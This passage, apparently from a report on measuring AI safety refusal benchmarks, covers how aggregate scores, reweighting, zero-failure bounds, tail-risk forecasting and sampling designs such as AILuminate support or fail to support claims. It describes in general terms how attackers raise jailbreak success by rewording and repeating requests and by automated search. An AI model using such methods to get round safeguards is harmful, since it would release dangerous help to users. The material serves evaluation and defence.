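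Copyright requests account for much of the difference. The attributes for plain and contextual requests had a correlation of 0.785, but the copyright attribute's correlation was only 0.451 with plain requests and 0.603 with contextual ones. Stewart and colleagues suggest that a model's answer to a copyright request depends mostly on what it memorised in training. A model that never learned a song's lyrics can't reproduce them, even if it doesn't refuse the request.

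Without the copyright requests, the single-attribute model had a log-loss of 0.293 and the two-attribute model 0.278. The two-attribute model still had the lower log-loss in every round, but by much less. The single-attribute model was also of the type that had fitted badly on the full set, and the audit doesn't report results without copyright requests for the two types that had fitted better. There is therefore strong evidence that copyright requests shouldn't be averaged with the others, but only weak evidence that the others measure more than one attribute.

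The audit's second test compared developers. If one attribute explained all the results, two models with the same $\theta$ should be equally likely to pass any given item, whoever built them. Stewart and colleagues sorted 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands by $\theta$ and compared pass rates within each band. On 13 items, the gap between the developers' models was larger than chance was likely to produce, even after correcting for the number of items tested. When the researchers matched models separately on plain, contextual and copyright requests, only one item still showed such a gap.

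A mixed score can create such differences. Models A and B have the same overall failure rate, so a tester would match them and find they differ on hate and cybercrime. Matching on hate alone wouldn't pair them. However, the separate estimates of $\theta$ come from the same items that the test examines, so they could absorb real differences between developers. Two cybercrime items still stood out when Stewart and colleagues matched models within HarmBench's seven categories.

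The 81 models were those on the leaderboard with complete results, and none is newer than November 2025. Many are close relatives, so they provide less evidence than 81 independent models would. The results also depend on HELM's strict scoring, and HarmBench's own classifier might have produced a different pattern. Borsboom's theory requires the attribute to cause the answers, but the audit tested only whether one attribute could account for their pattern.

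When several attributes are needed but they are strongly correlated, changing their weights usually preserves the order of models whose scores are far apart, though models with similar scores may swap places. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) estimated a separate $\theta$ for each of eight benchmarks. Across 134 models, the estimates from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, even though the two benchmarks cover different mixtures of topics.

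One factor explained only 47% of the variation across all eight benchmarks, and three explained 77%. The eight included tests of truthfulness and of willingness to answer harmless questions, so this is weaker evidence against a general refusal tendency than it seems. AdvBench grouped with a health benchmark instead of with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored only AdvBench and the health benchmark by matching phrases, so the grouping may partly reflect the scoring method.

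A single scale can also reproduce a benchmark's ranking without measuring a single attribute. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gave each model one latent score, $\theta$, on each of six benchmarks. Ranking the models by $\theta$ gave almost the same order as ranking them by raw score, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. But a single scale fitted to a mixed set of requests tends to depend on the proportions of each kind of request, as the average does.

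### Saturated datasets in an average

A saturated dataset affects an average much as self-harm does in the example of models A and B. Suppose one model fails on 10% of HarmBench and another on 40%, and both fail on 1% of each of three saturated datasets. Their average failure rates over the four datasets are 3.25% and 10.75%. The saturated datasets don't change the order, but they make both models look safer and shrink the gap from 30 points to 7.5. HELM Safety's overall score is a simple mean of its five datasets, but most of the differences it can show in how models refuse harmful requests come from HarmBench.

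Saturation is evidence that the models tested can handle those particular requests. It is weaker evidence about harmful requests in general, because the models may have learned the published prompts or their vocabulary. Saturation also depends on which models are tested, since weaker models might fail many of the same requests.

A large saturated dataset can still separate some models. On 1,000 items from AnthropicRedTeam, Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their values of $\theta$ ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. A score of 95.7% means 43 failures, while 99.9% means one. Near the top of the range, however, the order depends on a few replies, so a few errors by the judge could change it.

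### Reweighting to real traffic

Pollsters who reach too many older people often correct the result by giving each age group its true share of the population. This is called post-stratification. A tester can do the same with a benchmark by replacing each $w_h$ with the share of real harmful requests that fall in category $h$. The calculation is easy, but it has several requirements:

- The shares must come from the population that the score is meant to describe, and the tester must sort the benchmark and the real requests by the same rules.
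- Within each category, the model must fail about as often on the benchmark's requests as on real ones, which is doubtful if users word theirs less bluntly.
- Heavily weighted categories need plenty of requests. HarmBench has 25 on harassment. If harassment made up 70% of real harmful requests and a model failed on 10% of them, this category alone would add a margin of error of about 8 points, even if the 25 were a random sample.

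The first requirement is hard to meet because the share of each kind of request varies widely between sources of real requests. Li and colleagues collected 19,829 English prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M that two automatic filters both labelled unsafe. Hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation dominated the collection, so the researchers capped each category in their final test set. Even with the cap, those three made up 46 of the 68 prompts they took from the collection. They don't report the exact shares before the cap.

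More than half of the ChatGPT prompts in the study by Yuan and colleagues concerned illicit wrongdoing, which includes cybersecurity and biological risks. Weights based on these prompts might favour model B, while weights based on LMSYS-Chat-1M would probably favour model A, which is better on hate. However, the ChatGPT prompts were chosen to evaluate models, and Yuan and colleagues don't claim that they match the proportions in ChatGPT's traffic.

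The choice of filter also affects the shares. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), which introduced the collection, lists requests that OpenAI's moderation tool missed, including one for an erotic story and one for a story about rape. Li and colleagues kept only prompts that both filters flagged, so any kind of request that either filter tends to miss is underrepresented.

### From refusal rates to exposure

Yu and colleagues tried this kind of reweighting with published figures. They took models' refusal rates on AIR-Bench 2024 and estimated from WildChat how common four kinds of content are in real use. Sexual content made up 5.93% of messages, violence and extremism 0.79%, hate and toxicity 0.14%, and self-harm 0.05%. For each category they calculated

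$$\text{exposure}=(1-\text{refusal rate})\times\text{share of messages}$$

Claude 3 Opus refused 69% of the sexual requests and 83% of the requests about violence and extremism. These rates are fairly similar, but they imply 18.5 sexual replies per 1,000 messages and only 1.4 violent or extremist ones.

Yu and colleagues conclude that systems with similar scores can differ by an order of magnitude in the risk they pose in use. Their figures show a gap that large between categories, but not between systems. The four categories add up to between 11.6 and 48.6 per 1,000 messages for each of the 20 models, so the highest total is only about four times the lowest. The totals do change some rankings, as these four models show.

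| Model | Overall refusal rate | Refusal rate for sexual content | Implied exposure per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 84.7% | 82.6% | 11.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84.4% | 68.8% | 20.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 71.9% | 65.3% | 23.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.9% | 80.2% | 13.7 |

Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus have almost the same overall refusal rate, but Opus's implied exposure is 72% higher. Llama 3 8B has a much lower overall refusal rate than Opus, yet its implied exposure is also lower. Yu and colleagues' claim that their method preserves the ranking of models is true within a single category, but not when the categories are added together.

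These totals mostly measure models' willingness to write sexual content, which some companies allow. Fraud, hacking and weapons do not affect the totals because the calculation has no WildChat shares for them. It also assumes that models would treat WildChat's sexual messages like AIR-Bench's prompts, which are based on what laws and company policies forbid. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and present the results as an illustration of the method.

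### Rare requests and severity

Weighting by frequency can hide a model's worst failures. With the WildChat shares, complying with every self-harm request would add only 0.5 replies per 1,000 messages to a model's total, while complying with one percentage point more of the sexual requests would add 0.6. Requests for help with mass killing are presumably much rarer than self-harm requests, so a model could comply with all of them without any visible effect on its score.

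The usual remedy is to multiply each category's frequency by the severity of the harm, which can reverse a ranking again. With weights of 70/20/10, model A scores better than model B because hate is 3.5 times as common as cybercrime. If helping with a cybercrime request does, on average, more than 3.5 times as much harm as helping with a hate request, B becomes the safer model. A tester who uses severity weights therefore needs a defensible estimate of that ratio.

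Yu and colleagues, for example, estimate the yearly cost of copyright claims against a chatbot with 1,000 daily users by multiplying five numbers.

| Factor | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a copyright jailbreak works | 0.6% | GPT-4 Turbo's result on HarmBench |
| Share of messages that are jailbreaks | 0.95% | WildChat |
| Lawsuits per alleged infringement | 0.2% | American court cases divided by takedown notices |
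| Messages per year | 3.65 million | Ten per user per day |
| Typical court award | $31,591 | 202 American awards, 2011–2020 |

The product is about $13,000 a year, or $10,000 with their rounding. Some of the factors are rough substitutes for what the calculation needs. The second, for example, counts every jailbreak as an attempt to get copyrighted text and leaves out people who ask for it without a jailbreak. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and aim only for the right order of magnitude.

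The figure for court awards is a bigger problem. It is an average on a logarithmic scale, which describes a typical case and is little affected by a few enormous awards. Calculating an expected cost requires the ordinary average. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the ordinary average is about 13 times as high, and the expected cost rises to well over $100,000. Rare, extreme outcomes can dominate the expected harm even for copyright, where courts set a dollar amount for each case.

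Most other harms have no such price. To weight categories by severity, a tester would need a common unit for a leaked address, a suicide and a chemical attack, and an estimate of how much the model's help raises the chance of each. Yu and colleagues found that 36 of 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify them by citing research, industry standards or usage policies. Many scales also only rank harms. A harm rated 4 is worse than one rated 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so averaging the ratings has no clear meaning.

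Severity ratings can still be useful without an average. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the actions of AI agents (models that can use tools) on a scale that starts at 0 for no consequential action. A filter on the tools reduced the attack success rate to zero, but in one episode (2%) the agent still reached level 4 by another route. The full distribution of ratings includes this episode, which the count of successful attacks left out.

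A tester who can't defend a set of severity weights can publish the failure rate for each category and let readers apply their own weights. For the few categories where a single harmful answer could be catastrophic, the tester can set a separate limit on the failure rate. A model that complied with 30% of requests about nerve agents would then fail the test, however rarely it complied with other harmful requests.

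## From a finite set of prompts to requests not yet seen

An upper bound on a model's failure rate for nerve-agent requests could apply only to the requests in a benchmark, or also to similar ones that nobody has tested. The margin of error is usually wider when untested requests are included.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this distinction. The report, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February as AI 800-3, defines benchmark accuracy as a model's performance on a fixed set of test items, and generalized accuracy as its performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. The same distinction applies to failure rates.

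### Two margins of error for one score

Suppose a tester sends each of $n$ requests $k$ times, and the model complies with request $i$ with probability $p_i$. The average over all the replies estimates both failure rates, but with different variances:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{benchmark}}=\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{k}\qquad \operatorname{Var}_{\text{generalized}}=\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{k}+\operatorname{Var}(p)\right]$$

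The shared term comes from randomness in the model's replies and shrinks as the tester repeats each request. The extra term, $\operatorname{Var}(p)$, comes from differences between requests and shrinks only if the tester adds new requests.

The table applies these formulas to two invented models that each comply with 3% of 400 requests on average.

| Model | Attempts per request | 95% margin for these 400 requests | 95% margin for similar requests |
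|---|---|---|---|
| Always complies with 12 requests and always refuses 388 | 1 | 0 | ±1.7 points |
| The same model | 10 | 0 | ±1.7 points |
| Has a 3% chance of complying with any request | 1 | ±1.7 points | ±1.7 points |
| The same model | 10 | ±0.5 points | ±0.5 points |

The first model is completely predictable on the benchmark, but another 400 similar requests might have included 6 or 18 that it answers. Repeating the original 400 can't reduce that uncertainty.

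NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, explains that the usual standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by $\sqrt{n}$, is valid for generalized accuracy but gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. It also warns that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark's own items but not on the wider set.

Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which other fields have long used. A simple version resembles the item response models that Stewart and colleagues fitted to HarmBench. It treats the items' difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the spread of those difficulties from the combined results of all the tested models.

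They tried this on 22 language models and three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, none of which tests refusal. The mixed models gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averages did, with narrower intervals. The mixed models also separated two kinds of inconsistency. A set of language models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, but their results differed more from question to question on the task about small tables of data, and they more often gave different answers to the same question on the task about logical fallacies.

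The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. A tester can check some of these against the data, but no formula determines which requests count as "similar". Both the simple average and the mixed model treat the items as a random sample from a wider set, so the result applies to whatever set could have produced them that way. For most of AdvBench, that might be the further requests that the same version of Vicuna would have written from the same 50 examples. The interval would be the same if a reader took "similar requests" to mean the requests that criminals send, but nobody has defined that population or sampled from it.

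### When a model refuses everything

If a model refuses all 400 requests, the usual formula gives a failure rate of 0% with a margin of error of zero. That margin would be right only if the model never failed, which 400 refusals can't establish. It is better to calculate the highest true failure rate that would still leave a reasonable chance of seeing no failures in 400 requests.

If the true rate is $p$ and the $n$ prompts are independent random draws, the model refuses all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% limit:

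$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It is slightly too high for small samples, giving 30% for ten prompts when the exact limit is 26%.

The last column of the next table shows what each limit would allow in a service that receives 10,000 harmful requests a day.

| Independent prompts, all refused | Upper 95% limit | Daily failures at that limit |
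|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 60 | 4.9% | About 490 |
| 100 | 3.0% | About 300 |
| 400 | 0.75% | About 75 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | About 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, but the test alone can't establish that. A model that refuses all ten of SORRY-Bench's fraud requests might still help with one fraud request in four. To support its claim that its chatbot would help with fewer than 5% of forbidden requests, the bank needs at least 59 independent prompts without a failure. Its sixty requests would be just enough if they were a random draw from what customers ask. One failure among the sixty would raise the limit to 7.7%.

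Near-duplicate prompts raise the upper limit on the failure rate after a perfect record. If a model always treated AdvBench's near-duplicates the same way, the benchmark's 520 prompts would count as 58, and the limit would rise from 0.6% to 5.0%.

Some researchers use a two-sided interval, which replaces the 0.05 in the formula with 0.025 and raises the limit to about $3.7/n$. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies this version to repeated replies to one fixed prompt. There $n$ counts replies, so even a million safe replies would set no limit on the failure rate for any other prompt.

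*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a study of automated AI evaluation, is a good example of how to report finding zero errors. None of the 20 components in its test triggered a false positive, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-positive rate. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept any limit below 20%, so the test passed. They added that the result was no guarantee for "unseen component classes".

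### Precision without coverage

*SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) clearly shows the gap between precision and coverage. It has 3,000 prompts about dangerous uses of six sciences, 500 for each science. To make testing cheaper, the researchers also drew a random subset of 300 prompts, 50 per science. Models' scores on the subset correlated with their scores on the full set at 0.997, and the two rankings correlated at 0.990.

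Sampling theory predicts such close agreement. The subset is a random sample from a complete list, and its margin of error is at most about 6 points for any one model. That is small compared with the difference between the two models the paper highlights, GPT-4.1, which gave harmful replies to 50.3% of the prompts, and DeepSeek-R1, which did so for 84.9%. A developer can therefore reasonably run the 300 prompts to estimate how a model would score on the 3,000.

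But the agreement provides no information about requests outside the 3,000, because every choice that shaped the full set also shaped the subset. Jiang and colleagues took hazardous terms from official sources, such as an American fire safety standard that rates chemicals. They placed the terms in request templates, some from AdvBench and some their own, and had GPT-4o-mini write variations. They then ran the resulting prompts through three small models and discarded those that drew no harmful reply from any of them.

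They reasoned that a stronger model would probably refuse such a prompt or lack the knowledge to answer it. But a stronger model may know things that the small ones don't, and a question that only it can answer could be among the most dangerous. The screening would tend to remove that question from the full set, and therefore from the subset, and the correlation would still be just as high.

Developers' own tests can have the same limitation. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that violate the company's policy, plus or minus 0.29 percentage points. Anthropic ran this shortened evaluation only in English, so the narrow margin doesn't account for how the model would have handled the same requests in Hausa.

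### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Even a perfectly representative benchmark would probably miss a failure that happens once in a million requests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, calculate that a model that fails at that rate and receives a million queries a day would produce one harmful reply a day on average. The chance of at least one on any given day would be about 63%.

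In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues try to predict such failures from a much smaller test. They estimate each request's elicitation probability, which is how likely it is to produce a harmful reply, instead of recording whether the model complied once. This estimate is informative even if every reply in the test was safe, because it distinguishes a request with a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply from one with a one in a billion chance.

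Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ reaches. Jones and colleagues draw on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. It leads them to assume that, for large $n$,

$$-\log Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-c}$$

They fit $C$ and $c$ to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend the curve. Suppose one request in 100 has a probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third each time the requests become ten times rarer, one request in 10,000 would reach $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 would reach $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%.

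In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among another 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test results was too low 72% of the time. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which misses other ways of giving the same instructions.

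The method assumes that the test requests and the later ones come from the same distribution. The experiment guaranteed this, because one model wrote all the requests for a given substance from the same instruction. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could use past queries or a small public trial instead. They acknowledge that real attackers may change their requests in response to the model, but they didn't study that case.

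*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what happens when a test lacks a rare but risky kind of request. In one experiment, users try to make a model reveal a password, and 0.32% of the prompts contain specially optimized attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually includes none of these attacks, while a later set of 891 usually includes at least one. A curve fitted to the smaller test then describes only the ordinary prompts, and its forecast for the later set can be far too low.

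The forecast also failed on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the probability that a model's reply to WildChat prompts marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tried. An offensive first word is a poor measure of dangerous help, but the result gives reason for caution about the method. WildChat's prompts came from many people with different aims, so a small sample of them is more likely to miss a risky kind of request than a small sample of a single model's output.

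Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In the password experiment, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks much less likely. The training requires a large collection of prompts that includes the rare kinds of request, or at least resembles later use, so it doesn't help with kinds of request nobody has thought of.

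Estimating elicitation probabilities by brute force can take thousands of replies per request. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies more often, sample from this unsafe version, and then correct for the alteration. Each harmful reply counts in proportion to

$$\frac{\text{its probability under the original model}}{\text{its probability under the unsafe version}}$$

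Five hundred replies per request were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

Another test of the forecasts used 309 StrongREJECT requests, each reworded in 25 ways. It used a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst risks in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But a random split leaves versions of almost every request on both sides. The experiment therefore supports forecasts about new wordings of requests the tester already has, but is much weaker evidence about new requests.

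### Attackers who choose and repeat

An average failure rate measures how likely a model is to fail on a request picked without knowing how it will respond. An attacker can try many requests and keep whatever works, so the failure rate on the most effective request matters more than the average. If a model always complies with one request in 100 and refuses the rest, its average failure rate is 1%, but an attacker who knows which request works succeeds every time.

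Attackers can choose how to word a request even when their aim is fixed, as when someone wants a nerve agent and has no use for help with tax fraud. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, had about a one-in-a-million chance of replying harmfully to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. With the most effective of 25 rewordings, none designed as a jailbreak, the chance was 19%.

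Attackers can also send the same request again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | More than 99.9% |

Huang and colleagues tested their jailbreak with 392 replies per request, which explains much of why it looked so effective. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

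Real models often give a harmful reply if a request is repeated enough times. Angell and colleagues sent five small models the 313 StrongREJECT requests without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, at least one reply was harmful for 74.0% of them. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. Qwen2.5 7B tied with Llama on the first measure but did better on the second, with 63.9%.

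The larger figures could be partly due to judging errors. If 10,000 replies were sampled per request, an automatic judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to about 63% of requests, even if every reply were safe. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, but counting the requests that get at least one harmful reply requires an extremely accurate judge.

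Putting a benchmark's average failure rate into the formula is also a mistake, because $p$ has to be the chance for one particular request. Of the two invented models with a 3% average, the one with a 3% chance on every request would have complied at least once with about 95% of the requests after 100 attempts at each, while the one that always answers the same 12 would still be at 3%.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate how the chance of success varies between requests before extrapolating to larger numbers of attempts. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. One jailbreak in their tests succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but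 had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single attempts would mislead a developer who faces persistent attackers.

Feng and colleagues extrapolate to more attempts at the same requests, not to new requests. They say the fitted values apply to the chosen set of requests under a particular attack and judge, and that these values may change if the requests do.

### Why one failure can outweigh many passes

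A tester can prove that a model has a weakness without a representative sample. If a model gives someone a workable recipe for nerve gas, the claim that it never does so is false, however unusual the request was. Chouldechova and colleagues note that testers often attack models to find this kind of "existence proof", without trying to measure how often the attacks work.

A failure is valid only if the request is harmful, the reply actually helps, and the tester used the model under conditions that matter. A reply that explains how to use a dating app, or only translates a harmful request back into English, is not a valid failure.

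A valid failure also doesn't show how common the weakness is. Even if a tester drew 400 requests at random and saw one failure, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.013% to 1.2%. If the tester searched for months to find a request that worked, the failure gives no estimate of the rate among ordinary users. That failure may still justify delaying a release if the harm is grave.

Nazeri and colleagues show the same asymmetry for a single prompt. A model builds its reply one token at a time, so anyone with access to the probability of each token can calculate the exact chance of a given reply. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful replies and add up their probabilities. The total is a lower bound on the true chance of harm, because any harmful replies they missed would only add to it. This bound is certain however they search, as long as the judge is right about the replies. To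 get a useful upper bound in the same way, they would have to account for nearly all possible replies, which is impossible in practice.

Passes are much weaker evidence than failures. A thousand refusals in a row would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.3% if the prompts were independent random draws from the population of interest. Without such a draw, they show only that the model refused those thousand prompts on those attempts. The repeated StrongREJECT requests suggest that a model may not refuse the same prompt every time.

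A careful developer can describe a pass as the result of a search. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for its model Fable 5.1. That wording leaves open whether such a jailbreak exists. How reassuring it is depends on how many people searched, for how long and with what methods, since a short, careless search could have led to the same statement.

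## Sampling designs that support wider claims

To extend a score beyond the requests tested, a tester needs a documented way of choosing those requests. Nobody can sample at random from all harmful requests, so benchmark builders use substitutes, which support quite different claims. They write a balanced set and keep part of it private, take requests from users' conversations, pick prompts to suit each model, or keep prompts that earlier models failed on.

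### Balanced sets with hidden prompts

AILuminate is the most elaborate benchmark of the first kind. MLCommons considered more than 25 possible suppliers, asked six for full proposals and hired three to write the prompts. Ghosh and colleagues report that each supplier wrote about a third of the prompts, spread evenly over 12 hazards and two types of user. "Naive" users ask directly for something harmful, while "knowledgeable" users add a simple excuse, such as claiming to be AI safety researchers. Each half of the benchmark has about 167 prompts for each of the 72 combinations of supplier, hazard and user type.

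MLCommons then drew the practice set and the official set at random from the same pool. Few refusal benchmarks select prompts at random like this. If a system fails on 10% of the 12,000 official prompts, the margin of error for its failure rate across the pool is about half a percentage point. Random selection also helps researchers judge the official prompts while those stay hidden, because the practice set is a fair sample of the same pool. A tenth of the practice set is openly available, and researchers can request the rest.

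The two sets also offer a way to detect training on the test. If a system's true failure rate were 10% on both halves, the difference between its two scores would usually be less than

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.10\times 0.90}{12{,}000}}\approx 0.8\text{ percentage points}$$

A system that did much better on the practice set than on the hidden set would probably owe some of its practice score to having seen the prompts. However, MLCommons let suppliers write some prompts as variants of a common seed, provided they weren't essentially the same. A random draw puts variants of one seed in both sets, so a developer who trained on the practice set could improve on the hidden set too, and the gap between the two scores would stay small.

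Secrecy is also hard to maintain. To test a commercial model over the internet, MLCommons has to send the hidden prompts to the company that runs it. MLCommons therefore keeps reserve prompts that it can swap in, and it can permanently ban developers who break its rules. One rule forbids tuning a system to selectively refuse the benchmark's topics.

The bigger limitation is that three suppliers wrote all the prompts in the pool. MLCommons describes the prompts as "designed to replicate distinct hazardous scenarios", but there is little evidence that they resemble real requests. Fifteen volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism, at most 750 prompts across four languages. Ghosh and colleagues didn't use recorded conversations, an approach they call "almost impossible given user privacy requirements and the nature of the prompts".

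MLCommons is unusually open about such gaps in its AILuminate benchmark. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the builders of an earlier version had listed problems that could give people a false sense of safety. The AILuminate paper includes a longer list and marks which remedies MLCommons adopted. One problem is that a benchmark may not capture how a task varies in the real world. The list gives three remedies for this, including collecting prompts from systems in use, but MLCommons had adopted none of them. It also hadn't published a comparison of its prompts with those sent to a working product.

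Ghosh and colleagues also warn that an expert who adapted to a particular model would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe replies. In one of their side studies, an automatic search raised the effectiveness of prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

The official grades need as much care as the prompts. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit of 0.1% violating replies. The others depend on how the reference system performs. The scale in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, an earlier version of the benchmark used in the October run, implies a reference score of about 15.4%. A system graded "Good" could therefore give violating replies to between 7.7% and 23.1% of the prompts. The true rates are probably somewhat lower, because MLCommons tuned its automatic judge to miss few unsafe replies, which makes it flag many safe ones.

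A system's relative grade can also change when the system doesn't. If a system fails on 15% of prompts and the reference's failure rate falls from 15.4% to 8%, the system drops from "Good" to "Fair". Ghosh and colleagues want this to happen because it raises expectations over time, but buyers can't compare grades from different years without the underlying percentages.

In the v0.5 jailbreak test, 35 of 39 systems got a lower grade under attack than without one. MLCommons did not publish the attack texts, to avoid helping people misuse them, and it also withheld the systems' names. Withholding the texts is easy to defend, but it means outsiders can't check whether the attacks are varied or realistic. Without the names, the results can't help anyone choose a system.

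Combining public tests is much cheaper than hiring suppliers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public evaluations with a new set of attacks and also measures whether models answer harmless requests. But combining public tests doesn't define a population of requests, and the public prompts may have been in the models' training data.

### Requests from a developer's own traffic

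Unlike outside testers, the company that runs a chatbot has a list of what its users typed. It can draw a random sample from that list, but first it has to find the harmful requests.

Suppose the bank's chatbot received a million messages in six months, and an automatic filter flagged 10,000 of them. Staff read all 10,000 and confirm that 6,000 are forbidden requests. They also read 2,000 messages drawn at random from the 990,000 that the filter passed, and find ten more forbidden requests. At that rate, the 990,000 messages would contain about 4,950 forbidden requests, with a 95% interval from about 2,400 to 9,100. The filter may have missed almost half of the forbidden requests, and the bank has only ten examples of the requests it missed.

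Those missed requests matter because polite wording may cause the filter to miss a request and the chatbot to comply with it. If the chatbot complied with 3% of the flagged requests and 20% of the missed ones, its overall failure rate would be about 11%, but a test based on flagged messages alone would show 3%.

Developers also choose traffic for purposes other than estimating a rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) both use the heading "Evaluations with Challenging Prompts". Challenging prompts help measure progress once models pass the easy ones, but the failure rate on them doesn't show how often models fail for ordinary users.

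The GPT-6 Astra card also has a section on false statements, "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users". Like the public incidents in RealHarm, user reports would be a poor sampling frame for harmful requests, because someone pleased with a harmful answer won't flag it. Another section uses simulations of "Internal Codex Traffic" to forecast misbehaviour by OpenAI's coding agent. This traffic may predict well how the agent will behave for the company's own engineers, but criminals will make different requests.

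Anthropic's 98.76% figure for Claude Opus 4.1 raises the same issue. Before applying it to users, a reader would need to know how Anthropic assembled the prompts and how they compare with the violating requests users send.

Even a random sample of a log is a flawed test of a new model. After the opening message, each user message in a recorded conversation responds to what the old model said. If the new model answers differently, the rest of the conversation no longer fits. A tester can send only the opening message, which misses harms that develop over several messages, or have another model play the user, which makes the later messages artificial. The requests in a log also depend on what people expected the old model to do. Users who learned that it refused malware requests may have stopped sending them.

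Privacy limits who can check the results. Customers' messages may include names, account numbers and confessions, so a company can't publish its sample as is, and removing these details changes the prompts. Instead, an outside evaluator could draw the sample on the company's premises and publish only the number of requests, failures and filter errors in each category. Readers would have to trust the evaluator, but that is better than trusting the company being graded.

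Traffic samples are also a poor way to find rare and very dangerous requests. It works better to start by working out what an attacker might try, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this kind of "threat modeling" for biological and chemical threats. A narrow test of this kind found a serious gap before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, running without its separate biological filters, rarely refused requests for help evading screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. Every variant with full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout.

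A random sample of ordinary ChatGPT messages would probably have contained no such requests. But SecureBio's second result is weaker evidence than its first because OpenAI knew about the failure when it updated the model. A new set of similar requests would better test whether the fix was general.

### Tests that adapt to each model

Adaptive tests of language models work similarly to an eye exam. Once a patient reads the large letters easily, the optician skips to lines the patient can only just make out.

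Wang and colleagues' method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, looks for prompts that a model refuses about half the time, because replies to those prompts give the most information about the model. In the method's statistical model, the information from one reply is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of refusal. This product is 0.25 for a prompt the model refuses half the time and 0.0099 for one it refuses 99% of the time, so one reply to the first prompt gives about as much information as 25 replies to the second.

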